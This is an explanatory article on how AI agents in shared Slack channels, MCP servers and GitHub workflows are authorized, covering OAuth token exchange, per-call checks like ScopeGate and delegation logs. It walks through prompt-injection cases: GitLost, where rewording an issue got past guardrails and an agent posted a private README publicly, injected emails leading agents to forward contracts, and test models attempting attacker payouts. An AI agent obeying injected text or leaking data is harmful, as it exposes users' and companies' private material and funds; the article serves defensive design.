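Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity and permission management software. The article's evidence is weaker than its reasoning. It presents four critical vulnerabilities from 2025, in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, as one pattern of failing to check who receives data. Checking a channel's members would not have stopped any of them, because in three the data went to an attacker's server and in the fourth the attacker impersonated a user. Beede's finding that agents leaked colleagues' Gmail and Zoom data in shared Slack threads is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

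Claude Tag does take the audience into account when a channel includes guests, who are outsiders a company has admitted to particular Slack channels. By default, Claude doesn't work in channels with guests. An administrator can choose a setting called "Channel only", which lets Claude answer but without anything it would otherwise inherit from the workspace. Under any setting, Claude won't search the workspace while a guest is in the channel because, according to Anthropic, the results could include content the guest can't see in Slack. This applies Kolhe's principle, but only to the distinction between guests and members. Ana and Chi are both members, so Claude Tag treats them as the same audience.

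Neither Kolhe's calculation nor the least-privileged-member rule covers people who join the channel later. Tenable points out that a new member can read a channel's earlier messages. If the assistant summarized all 10 documents on Monday, when everyone present could read them, someone who joins on Friday can still read the summaries, even if an administrator has removed all of the assistant's access by then.

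### What has changed since June 2026

When Anthropic published its model, it promised two additions. An "identity-aware overlay" would apply the intersection rule, letting Claude act only if both the channel's profile and the requester's own permissions allowed the action. A one-time grant would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. Borah wrote in August that neither had shipped and advised companies to plan as though the overlay did not exist.

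That advice still held in early December. Anthropic's *Release notes* have no entry for either addition up to November 6, though a November 5 entry mentions unnamed "additional access controls" for the Enterprise plan. A missing entry proves little, since the notes also omit features that did ship. The product documentation is better evidence. Anthropic still states there that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked", which would be false in a channel with the overlay switched on. There was no sign of the one-time grants either.

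Anthropic did add a way for people to use their own connected tools in a channel. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* describes an early version for a limited number of organizations, and by December every organization on the Team plan had the feature. If Ana asks Claude in the channel to find a free half hour in Ana's calendar, Claude first asks for permission in a prompt that only Ana can see. It then works with Ana's permissions and records the work under Ana's name. If Chi asks for the same thing, Claude can offer to use Chi's calendar but never Ana's. Scheduled work can't use anyone's personal tools.

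This restores Ana's access to all 60 documents in the channel without giving Chi a way to request them. It does not change how the channel's shared connectors work. Anthropic confirms that if a shared connector can open a document that the requester can't, Claude will still read and summarize it for them.

It also makes the audience problem more pressing, because material from one person's private tools can appear to a whole channel. Claude Tag's safeguard is a review before posting. Ana can approve every result herself, or let Claude post directly unless an automatic check flags sensitive content, such as pay records or an unannounced plan. Anthropic describes the check as a screen, not a guarantee, and it doesn't test whether the others in the channel have the same access as Ana. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require people to review every result that draws on their own tools,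 in which case Ana has to judge each time whether Ben and Chi may see it.

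## Checking the requesting user's permissions

Designers can make Chi's own permissions count in two ways when Chi asks the assistant for a document. The assistant can call the document store with a delegated token, a credential that carries the requester's rights and that the requester has allowed it to use. Or the assistant can keep its shared account while the store looks up both its permissions and the requester's on every call. The store then applies the intersection rule, which allows an action only if both sets of permissions include it:

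allowed = P(agent) ∩ P(requester).

Either way, the requester's excess access falls to zero. Ben's request reaches 30 documents instead of 100, and Chi's request for the reorganization plan fails.

Giving the assistant a token with all of the requester's rights produces a different result from the intersection rule when the requester has access that the assistant lacks. Suppose Ana also has 25 private notes that the assistant's account can't open. The token would let the assistant open 85 documents, including the notes, while the intersection rule would limit it to the other 60. GitHub applies the intersection rule when an app acts on behalf of a user, and Anthropic has promised a version of it for Claude Tag.

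The rule can also block too much. At Tymshare, a strict intersection would have protected the billing records but also stopped the compiler from recording its statistics. Designers therefore have to list the operations that an agent performs for its own purposes, such as updating a search index, and run those under the agent's permissions alone. If a requester can choose the target of such an operation, the exception recreates the confused deputy problem.

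### Trading one token for another

To apply the intersection rule, the document store has to know who is asking and which agent is calling. A token can carry both names. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), describe how a program gets one from an authorization server, the software that issues tokens. The standard doesn't mention AI, but it fits the assistant well. If Ben has signed in and the assistant's software holds a token that identifies Ben, the exchange goes like this:

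1. The software sends the authorization server two tokens. The `subject_token` identifies Ben, the person on whose behalf it is asking, and the `actor_token` identifies the assistant. The request also names the document store as the destination and "read" as the scope.
2. The server validates both tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for Ben. Ben's token can contain a field called `may_act` that names the assistant as an authorized actor.
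3. The server issues a new token for the document store. Its `sub` field names Ben, its `act` field names the assistant, and other fields give the scope and the expiry time. One example in the standard lasts a minute and another an hour.
4. The software attaches the new token to its call, and the store reads both names before it decides.

If the software leaves out the `actor_token`, the store can't distinguish the assistant from Ben, which the standard calls impersonation. The table below compares the options, counting Ana's 25 private notes and assuming the scope covers every document.

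| Credential on the call | Ben's requests reach | Ana's requests reach | Name the store can log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account's token | 100 | 100 | The assistant |
| Token that impersonates the requester | 30 | 85 | Ben or Ana |
| Token that names both, with the intersection rule | 30 | 60 | Ben or Ana, through the assistant |

The standard by Jones and colleagues requires the service to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, but it leaves the policy, including the intersection rule, to whoever builds the system. A store that checks only `sub` would open Ana's private notes even though the token also names the assistant.

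The standard has a similar gap when one agent hands work to another. The new token lists the earlier agents inside the `act` field, but the service must ignore them when it decides on access. So if the assistant passes Ben's task to an agent with wider permissions, the assistant's limits no longer apply unless the authorization server has narrowed the token. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared the standard with eight requirements for governing agents. They found that it records who delegated to whom, only partly ensures that each handover narrows the permissions, and doesn't pass on revocations. An exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so the new token can keep working after someone revokes the original. This is a good reason to prefer the one-minute token.

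### Asking for one action on one page

A scope such as "edit" covers everything the service and its permission rules allow. If Chi may edit 200 of the wiki's pages, a token with that scope lets the assistant edit all 200, even if Chi asked it to correct only one. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396) adds a field called `authorization_details`, which can describe the permission much more specifically. Its main example is a bank transfer, where the request gives the amount, the currency and the recipient's account.

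For Chi's correction, the request could have the type "wiki page", the action "edit" and the identifier "page-417". A wiki that enforces the resulting token's limits would reject attempts to edit page 418 or delete page 417. The standard defines common fields for actions, identifiers and locations, but each service's designers decide which values are valid and what they mean.

Developers using this format can accidentally request more access than they need, because each entry requests every combination of the values it lists. An entry that lists "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations, so a program that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries.

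But Chi asked for "the launch page" without giving its number, 417. If the model searches the wiki and puts the page it chooses into the request, it can choose the wrong page and still get a valid token, as long as Chi may edit that page. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an alternative in which a program asks to read a medical record without knowing its number. The user selects the record on the authorization server's screen, and the server adds the identifier to the token. Chi could likewise pick the launch page from a list, which is safer but adds a step to every edit.

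There is also no standard way to determine whether one detailed request covers more access than another. Write permission may include read permission in one service but not in another. To narrow a token automatically, an authorization server needs separate comparison rules for each kind of request, which probably makes this approach expensive for a company that connects its agent to dozens of services.

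### Rules for the software in between

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server sits between the agent and a service such as the document store, and presents the service's operations as tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 28 revision, says a server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it and use a different token for its own calls to other services. This prohibits the easiest way for the server to act as Ben, which would be to accept whatever token the agent's software sends and forward it.

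Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains the dangers of forwarding a token, which it calls token passthrough. The document store may rely on validation that the MCP server never performed. Someone who steals a token for one service can try it on others. The store's logs may also name the wrong program as the source of the request, which makes an incident harder to investigate. The MCP server can avoid forwarding by using token exchange, in which it presents the token it received for Ben and gets a separate one for the document store.

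MCP's rule on confused deputies covers a narrower problem than the one Hardy described. Some MCP servers use a single identity with an outside service for every app that connects through them. Once Ben has approved that identity, Ben's browser stores the approval, and the outside service may skip its consent screen the next time. An attacker can then register a malicious app with the server and get Ben to click a link, which gives the app access as Ben without Ben's consent. These servers must therefore get Ben's consent for each new app before they contact the outside service. The rule keeps apps Ben hasn't approved from acting as Ben, but it doesn't determine which documents Ben may read.

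The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has received several drafts on agents. None of them is a standard yet:

- Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. The July version has authors from Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, among others.
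- *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), also from July, combines several OAuth extensions to cover users' consent and delegation through several agents.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token.
- *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, which Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) submitted, would have identified the specific agent when a program asks for a user's consent. It expired on February 26, 2026.

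The drafts mostly reuse existing parts. A company can build a check of the requesting user's permissions today, but it can't expect another company's agent or service to represent delegation the same way.

### Where the check falls short

Even if the bot checks the requesting user's permissions perfectly, its answer can reveal restricted information to other people in the channel. For example, an answer to Ben can draw on 20 documents that Chi, who can also see the channel, isn't allowed to read.

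**Scheduled tasks.** Suppose Ben asks for a summary of new documents every Monday at 6 a.m., when nobody is online to sign in. Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens while Ben is away. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, writes that the July revision clarifies how to request refresh tokens for long-running work. Under the revision, software should also keep the scopes it has already requested when it needs more. This avoids interruptions, but an agent that starts with permission to read and later gets permission to edit can end up with both for the rest of the task.

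The Monday task should also follow changes in Ben's permissions. If Ben loses access to 5 of the 30 documents, a store that looks up Ben's permissions on every read will allow only 25, but one that relies on a list of documents in the token will allow all 30 until the token expires. If Ben leaves the company, the task has no valid requester, so it should stop until someone else takes responsibility for it.

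**Threads with several requesters.** Suppose Ana asks the assistant in a thread for background on next year's budget, and it reads 12 documents that Ana is allowed to read but Chi isn't. Chi then asks it to list the five largest items. The model can answer from text already in its context, so it makes no tool call, and no service checks Chi's permissions. The company could start each requester with an empty context, but then colleagues couldn't build on one another's requests. It could also track who may read each piece of retrieved text, but this is difficult once the model has combined several pieces into a summary.

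The exchange request can include only one subject. If the software always uses the latest speaker, Chi can propose an edit, Ana can reply "sounds good", and the assistant will carry out Chi's plan with Ana's permissions. Requiring everyone involved to have permission would prevent this, but it would also limit the three colleagues to the 10 documents they can all access, just as scoping to the least-privileged member does.

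Some services can identify only the bot, because they accept one key for the whole company or have no account for the person who is asking. MCP servers that a whole company reaches with one shared credential have this problem. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, argues that MCP has it generally, because the protocol does not inherently carry the user's identity from the application to the server. That is too broad, since a server that implements MCP's authorization rules can get the user's identity from a verified token.

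For these services, the company has to put the check in the software that holds the key. That software needs its own record of who may do what, which can become outdated when somebody changes teams. Every call also has to go through the software, because anyone who obtains the key can call the service directly and avoid the check.

If Ana asks for a summary of a supplier's email, and text injected into the email causes the model to forward a contract that Ana is allowed to read, the check allows the forwarding. The check reduces the number of documents at risk from 100 to 60, but it can't detect that Ana didn't want to send anything.

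A narrower delegation reduces the risk further. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that issues a limited token for each delegated task and enforces the token's limits. They simulated a system with 8,100 possible actions and ran 2,000 random scenarios in which an attacker controlled one of the agents. With a single broad credential, that agent could perform all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5.

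This result follows almost directly from the design, because the researchers specified each task's permissions in advance. In practice, someone has to decide which permissions a task like "summarize the supplier's email" requires, and a hijacked agent can still misuse those permissions. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their tests included one successful attack, in which the attacker had a stolen token and could also impersonate the agent it belonged to.

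### Checking the wrong person's permissions

The requester check also works only if the software has identified the requester correctly. In October 2025, the security company AppOmni reported a flaw it named BodySnatcher in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for IT support and other internal work. Employees can use ServiceNow's chatbot from outside applications such as Slack, so the platform has to match each of these users to a ServiceNow account.

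AppOmni found two weaknesses in how integrations for AI agents identified the requesting user. Every customer's system had the same built-in secret, and anyone who presented it could claim to be a particular user by giving that person's email address, without a password or second factor. The platform then correctly checked the permissions of the impersonated user instead of those of the person making the request.

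AppOmni demonstrated that an outsider could pose as an administrator and get a ServiceNow AI agent to create another administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before making changes, but the impostor could provide it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts in October 2025, and an assessment added to the record in January listed no known exploitation.

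AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. It was an ordinary account-linking error, but the agent made it much more serious. AppOmni says the two weaknesses on their own carried little risk, because an attacker could do little more than send support staff misleading messages. ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the powerful agent. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor whenever a system links accounts.

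The flaw is a reason to prefer the intersection rule to tokens that carry all of a user's rights. If the agent takes on all of a user's permissions, an impostor posing as an administrator can do everything the administrator can. Under the intersection rule, an impostor at the invented company could reach at most the 100 documents the assistant can access, whoever they claimed to be.

A check can also fail by trusting a whole category of accounts. Claude Code GitHub Actions runs Anthropic's coding agent in response to events in a code repository, such as a new issue (a post that reports a bug or requests a change). By default, only people who could change the repository themselves were supposed to be able to start the agent. RyotaK (2026) reported in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the check looked up people's permissions but accepted every GitHub App without looking up anything.

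This was unsafe because anyone can create a GitHub App, and an app can open an issue in a public repository where nobody has installed it. A stranger could therefore submit text to an agent that had permission to change code. Trusting apps may have seemed safe because administrators usually install the apps in their repositories. Only one of the product's two modes also checked that the requester was a person. RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing apps by default.

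Even when the software identifies the right person, someone else may have edited that person's text. RyotaK described how an attacker with permission to edit issues could change a trusted user's issue before the agent read it. The agent would then follow the attacker's instructions as if the trusted user had written them. Anthropic responded by making the software ignore issues and comments edited after the event that triggered the agent.

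That protection works only if the software takes its cutoff time from the event that authorized the run. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a later flaw in which the software used a different event, by a user with fewer permissions, and so let in text written after the real authorization. Anthropic rated its severity 7.5 out of 10. Microsoft (2026) found a separate problem, since fixed, in which text from strangers could get the agent to read secret keys from its own environment. Someone with such a key may be able to act without the agent, and so avoid any check on who is making the request.

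### What a log has to record

Logs matter because some wrong actions will pass every check. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. For each action, the log needs at least five entries. They are shown here for Chi's edit, assuming Ana has to approve changes to the launch page.

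| Entry | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The company assistant | The edit looks like Chi's own work |
| Requester | Chi | The log shows only the shared account |
| Object | Page 417 | Nobody knows which page to restore |
| Action | Changed the launch date from May 4 to May 11 | A correction looks the same as a deletion |
| Approval | Ana approved this change at 2:07 p.m. | Nobody can tell whether a person agreed to it |

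A token issued through token exchange can identify the agent and the requester, and `authorization_details` can specify the object and the permitted action. The wiki still has to record what changed. The approval is harder to capture. If Ana clicks a button in Slack, neither the token nor the wiki's log will contain that decision unless a developer connects the systems. The record also has to include what Ana saw, because an approval for "edit the launch page" doesn't establish that Ana agreed to a particular date.

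Developers usually have to build a complete audit trail themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found none in the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents. They also want the log to reveal tampering, which matters most when an attacker controls the agent.

The log should also record how the software identified the requester. During a BodySnatcher attack, a log with all five entries could have listed an administrator as both the requester and the approver. If it had also included the fact that the only proof of identity was an email address, an investigator would have had a reason to doubt the name.

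## Checking each action outside the model

A check on the requester doesn't stop injected text from misusing the requester's own permissions, as happened when the assistant forwarded the contract during Ana's task. To prevent this, a company needs per-call authorization, in which software outside the model examines each tool call, with its actual argument values, and decides whether to allow it before it runs. In Ana's case, the software would decide whether the assistant may send that contract to that address.

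Per-call authorization differs from choosing which tools an agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* calls that choice "capability gating", where a capability is a tool, not the unforgeable reference that Hardy proposed. With capability gating alone, an assistant that has a tool for editing the wiki can use it on any page the shared account can edit. Per-call authorization could allow an edit to page 417 and refuse the same edit to page 418. Claude Tag's proxy does a coarse version of this by checking each request's destination against the administrator's rules.

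### What three frameworks check by default

Most developers rely on a framework for the code that turns a model's output into an action. In June 2026, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reported an audit of three frameworks: LangChain together with its sister project LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The researcher read specific versions of the public source code and found that, by default, none of the three checks the argument values in a model's call against a policy and refuses any call the policy doesn't permit.

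LangChain's code extracts a tool name and arguments from the model's output, looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. The form check can reject an account number of the wrong type, but it can't determine whose account it is. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but their return values don't block it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but doesn't record a security event.

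Stripe's toolkit lets developers choose which actions are available and use a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies. The audit didn't cover the server that Stripe hosts for agents, which may check more.

The audit doesn't treat these defaults as vulnerabilities, which seems fair because a framework can't know which bank account belongs to a company's supplier. The company has to provide that information. Developers can also add a human approval step in LangChain and LlamaIndex. But if a developer adds no checks, the agent runs every well-formed call, and nothing indicates that the checks are missing.

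### ScopeGate on one payout call

The same researcher built ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and decides whether to allow each call. The researcher tested it with a mock online shop that had two tools, one to change the account that receives the shop's earnings and one to issue refunds. The researcher fixed the model's output as a call to `update_payout_account` with the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`, rather than attacking a model until it failed. LangChain ran the call, and the mock shop recorded the attacker's account.

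The researcher then sent the identical call through ScopeGate. ScopeGate takes the call, some context from trusted software, and a policy that the system's operator has written. It checks them in this order:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for the tool's name in the policy. `update_payout_account` is there, so the check continues. An unlisted or misspelled tool would fail here.
2. **Authorization.** For each argument that the policy restricts, ScopeGate looks for the value in a list of permitted ones. The only permitted account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the tool never runs.
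3. **Money ceiling.** If the call had named the shop's own account, it would have reached this stage, which applies to tools that the policy marks as moving money. A refund must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling. A change of account has no amount to check.
4. **Idempotency.** Some tools require an idempotency key, an identifier for one intended operation that lets a payment service recognize a repeat. ScopeGate refuses the call if trusted software hasn't supplied a key.
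5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every stage. If the check itself produces an error, it refuses the call.

The second stage is the one that the audited frameworks lacked. For each restricted argument k, with A(k) as the list of permitted values, the condition is

value(k) ∈ A(k).

An injected instruction can change the value in a call but not the list of approved values, as long as no model helped write that list. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* applies this requirement even to preparation done long before the call. If a company let its agent compile a list of approved accounts from incoming invoices, an attacker could add an account by sending an invoice.

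ScopeGate refuses the attacker's account whether the model followed an injected instruction, had a hidden flaw from training, or made a mistake. It can do this only if every call to the tool passes through it, and any check that a company places in front of a shared key has the same weakness.

The published algorithm leaves some checks to the operator. It doesn't check arguments that the policy doesn't restrict. It applies the money ceiling to each call separately, so with a $500 ceiling, twenty $500 refunds could all pass if each had its own key. An operator who wants to limit the total also has to count calls.

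### How far the results go

ScopeGate allowed none of 48 fixed attacks, which included account names with invisible characters or lookalike letters, values of the wrong type, altered tool names and missing keys. This isn't surprising, because a value must exactly match an entry on the list. The tests mainly check whether the program follows its design, and an early version didn't. It accepted NaN ("not a number") as a refund amount. Comparing NaN with the ceiling returns false, so a rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling lets it through. The researcher fixed this before recording the final score.

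In an adaptive test, the researcher had the model GLM-5.2 attack ScopeGate 40 times and gave it the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized attempts. Nine others were malformed, and two were harmless calls that it correctly allowed. One attacking model with 40 tries is a small test, as the paper acknowledges. The same researcher also wrote the defence, the fixed attacks and the policy.

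The test for wrongful refusals was smaller still. Two models made five legitimate calls each, and ScopeGate refused none of the ten. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in ten would pass this test about 35% of the time. In daily use, most wrongful refusals would probably come from an outdated list. When the company hires a new supplier, ScopeGate will block the first payment until an operator adds the account, and people tired of waiting may ask for a looser policy.

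Both models also attempted an unauthorized payout in 10 of 10 trials when the injected text looked like a routine update from the finance department. ScopeGate refused every attempt. The models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, are cheap and fairly old. In the researcher's separate comparison of 27 models, cheaper ones attempted the injected action 60% of the time on average and flagship models 19%, with some flagships at or near zero. A better model therefore reduces how often the gate is needed, but there is no guarantee that it will resist the next injection.

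ScopeGate's lists of permitted values are the same for every requester. The paper's definition of per-call authorization includes who is asking, but the algorithm uses its context only to find the idempotency key. If the invented company put ScopeGate in front of its document store and listed all 100 documents as permitted, Chi's request for the reorganization plan would pass every stage. To block it, the company would need a separate list for each requester, changing the condition to value(k) ∈ A(k, requester). Chi's list would contain 10 documents. ScopeGate would then depend on other software to identify Chi correctly.

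### An agent that can only ask

GitHub Agentic Workflows removes all write permission from the agent. It runs agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating work in a code repository, and developers use it to sort incoming issues, investigate failed tests and update documentation. GitHub released it as a public preview on June 11 (GitHub, 2026). Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the company announced general availability for free and paid plans on October 28.

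GitHub's *Under the hood*, which explains the design, starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. Suppose a project uses an agent to answer new bug reports. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. A developer writes the agent's task in plain English and lists the kinds of changes it may request, such as comments. A compiler turns this file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow.
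2. Someone opens an issue, which starts the agent. The agent's token can read from GitHub but can't write to it.
3. The agent calls a tool named `add_comment`. A gateway checks that the request has the right fields and saves it to a file. No comment appears yet.
4. After the agent finishes, a separate job with write permission downloads the file.
5. That job checks the saved requests and carries out the ones that pass.

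The job checks the format and number of the requests, removes dangerous content and links to forbidden sites, and then checks which repository each request would change. It contacts GitHub to make a change only after these checks. The specification requires the job to reject the whole batch if it contains too many requests of one kind. Other failures affect only the request concerned.

The separation also keeps the write token away from the agent and gives an attacker less feedback. ScopeGate decides on calls while the agent is still working, and in the adaptive test the attacking model received the reason each call failed. GitHub's agent usually receives only confirmation that the gateway has recorded its request, so it has less opportunity to try variations until one works. Because of the delay, the agent can't use the result of one change when requesting the next. GitHub partly solves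 this with temporary identifiers for things that don't exist yet.

A separate write job doesn't mean a person reviews the changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that some configurations publish content or merge code automatically. Developers can also bypass the design. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the design's protections don't cover write permissions granted directly or jobs that developers write themselves.

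### Who chooses the target

For many kinds of change, a developer also sets the target, the issue or pull request that the write job may affect. GitHub offers three settings:

| Setting | What the job can change | Who chooses the item |
|---|---|---|
| `"triggering"` (the default) | The item whose event started the agent | Whoever caused the event |
| A number, such as 12 | Item 12, every time | The developer |
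| `"*"` | Any item that passes the other filters | The model |

With the first two settings, the write job takes the target from the triggering event or the developer's configuration. If injected text causes the agent to request a comment on issue 40 instead, the comment can't be posted there. GitHub requires the job to stop if the item it is about to change differs from the authorized one. ScopeGate checks the model's choice of account against a list, whereas these settings don't let the model choose the target.

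The invented company could use the same idea for its wiki. If Chi started the assistant from a button on the launch page, the software could lock the target to that page, and the model wouldn't have to find it among 1,000 pages. But Chi couldn't use the button to ask for a correction on every page that mentions the launch date. For that, the developer needs `"*"`, and the model again chooses which pages to edit.

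The default setting is safest when the triggering events come from trusted people. In a public repository, a stranger can open an issue, which becomes the triggering item. The stranger can't make the agent comment on someone else's issue, but can get it to comment on their own, where they will read it.

### Caps, filters and previews

The caps limit how much damage a misdirected agent can do in one run. By default, GitHub lets a workflow with the relevant permission post one comment, create one issue, close ten pull requests or add up to 50 labels, in five calls of up to ten labels each. Developers can raise or lower these numbers. Reports of security problems in the code have no default limit.

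A cap of one comment per run doesn't limit how many runs an attacker can start. If opening an issue starts a run, someone who opens 100 issues can get 100 comments. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can still use considerable resources within its limits, and recommends monitoring. The caps also count all actions equally, even though one merged pull request can do far more harm than 50 wrong labels.

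Filters narrow the choice that `"*"` gives the model. A developer can require an item to have certain labels, or a title with a certain prefix such as "[bot]", before the job will comment on it or close it. But the person who opens an issue writes its title, so a stranger can add the prefix too. A label is more reliable if only trusted people can add it, but not if the same agent can add the label and then act on the item.

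Developers can also restrict which labels the agent may add. GitHub checks a list of forbidden patterns before a list of allowed ones, so a label that matches both is forbidden. Projects often use labels to start other automated workflows, so an agent that can add any label may be able to start a workflow with wider permissions than its own. Separate rules determine which earlier comments an agent may edit.

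In preview mode, which GitHub calls staged mode, the job shows what it would have done but changes nothing. A developer can run a new workflow this way for a week and look for comments on the wrong issues or labels that make no sense. This is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, but it reveals less about attacks, since an attacker may not appear until after the developer turns preview mode off.

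### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma Security published GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that didn't need to get around any of these limits on writing. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

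The researchers opened an issue that looked like it came from a sales executive who had just met a customer. It included a request for the contents of a file in a private repository. An automated process assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched a README file, the introductory page of a code project, from one public and one private repository, and posted the text of both in a comment that anyone on the internet could read.

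According to Levi, GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers tried different wordings and found that a small change led the model to answer where it had previously refused. This suggests that the guardrail that failed depended on the model's judgment. An attacker can keep rewording an issue, so that kind of protection may work for a long time and then fail once, which is enough to publish a file.

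The repositories in the published evidence were Noma's own, so GitLost shows that the leak was possible, not that any company lost data this way. Noma, which sells security products for agents, rated the flaw critical. The severity for an organization depends on what its agent can read. GitHub's documentation from May 2026 shows that by default an agent could read only its own repository and public ones. Somebody had to add a token with wider access before it could read other private repositories.

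Once a developer had added the token, the agent could read everything the token covered unless the developer also set a narrower list. GitHub's software also picked up a token stored under a particular name, even if the workflow file didn't mention it, so a colleague reviewing the file could miss that the agent had access to private code.

The write restrictions did not stop the leak because the comment complied with them. The workflow had permission to comment. The comment went to the issue that had started the run, so it satisfied the strictest sensible target setting, and one comment is within the default cap. The text of a README doesn't look like a password or a malicious link, so a filter for those would be unlikely to remove it. GitHub's list of remaining risks includes the general problem that an agent may stay within its configured limits and still produce content that seems legitimate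 but is inappropriate in context.

### GitHub's response

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reported that Noma had disclosed its findings to GitHub. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* added that Noma had proposed a note in GitHub's documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. When the article appeared, GitHub had not added the note or responded to questions from The Register, a technology news site.

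GitHub's October specification addresses the problem by listing the exposure of private data in public places as a separate threat and describing a default guard that restricts what private workflows can send to public destinations. Developers can switch the guard off except in strict mode, where the compiler rejects that configuration. The setting that switches it off dates from July 12, six days after Noma's post, according to the code change recorded in GitHub's *feat* (2026). That record also mentions a second default, `forcePublicRepos`, whose name suggests it limits an agent to public repositories.

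The second default may matter more for GitLost. The specification describes the guard in terms of private workflows, while Noma's workflow ran in a public repository. If `forcePublicRepos` does what its name suggests, it would have stopped the agent from reading the private file. Either way, the new defaults contradict The Next Web's claim that the flaw has no fix in code. Ordinary software can keep private files away from an agent that posts in public, even though no patch makes a model immune to injected instructions.

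### Restricting what the agent reads

Limits on writing control where the agent's text goes and how much it writes, but not where it got the information. To prevent a leak like GitLost, the agent should be allowed to read only what its whole audience may see, as in a shared Slack channel. Anyone on the internet can read a comment in a public repository, so an agent that writes there should read only public material. If the invented company's assistant answered questions on a public page and none of its 100 documents were public, it could not safely read any of them.

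GitHub keeps strangers out of private repositories, and the attacker in Noma's demonstration couldn't have opened the file directly. The boundary failed because somebody had given an agent a token that could read the private repository and then let strangers send that agent requests. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), therefore went too far when he argued that a private repository "was never a security boundary" but only an organizational one.

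GitHub's documentation describes two controls on what an agent can read. The first is a list of repositories. If it is set to `"current"`, the agent's GitHub tools can read only the repository where the workflow runs, even if the token covers others. The second filters content by how far GitHub trusts its author. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* ranks merged code highest, then content from a repository's owners, members and collaborators, with text from unknown people near the bottom. In public repositories, GitHub automatically sets the filter to the second-highest level. That should stop the agent's GitHub tools from reading a stranger's issue, so Noma's workflow may have run without the filter.

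The trust filter protects secrets less well than the repository list does. It treats everything in a private repository as trusted, so it may hide the stranger's instruction but wouldn't hide the private file. If a trusted colleague, or an attacker using a colleague's account, asked the agent the same question in a public issue, the private text could still end up in the comment.

Per-call authorization can also restrict what an agent reads, if a company applies it to read calls as well as to payments and edits. In Noma's demonstration, the agent had to name the private repository to fetch its README. A list of permitted repositories, like ScopeGate's list of permitted accounts, would have blocked that call. A similar list could not have blocked the comment, because an operator cannot list every sentence an agent may write.

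The restriction makes some useful work harder. An agent that sorts public bug reports may need to read private code to find the cause of a bug. A company could let one agent investigate with private access and report only to employees, and have a second agent without that access reply in public. An employee would then have to decide which of the first agent's findings to share with the second.

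## How object identifiers affect what an agent can target

A list of permitted accounts or repositories works only if software can match its entries with the identifier that the model puts in a call. Whoever designs the tool chooses the form of that identifier. To correct the launch page, the invented company's assistant has to pass the wiki an identifier that picks out that page from 1,000. The identifier's form affects whether an attacker can guess it, whether anyone will notice if the model gets it wrong, and what another person could do with a copy.

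### Five ways to name a page

The simplest identifier is a readable name, such as "Launch page". Anyone can type it, and the wiki searches for a match. GitHub's write job also accepts some names. For example, an agent can give a milestone's title, and the job looks up the milestone's number. People can check a name easily, but two pages can share one. Someone who can create wiki pages could make a second "Launch page" and wait for the assistant to quote from it.

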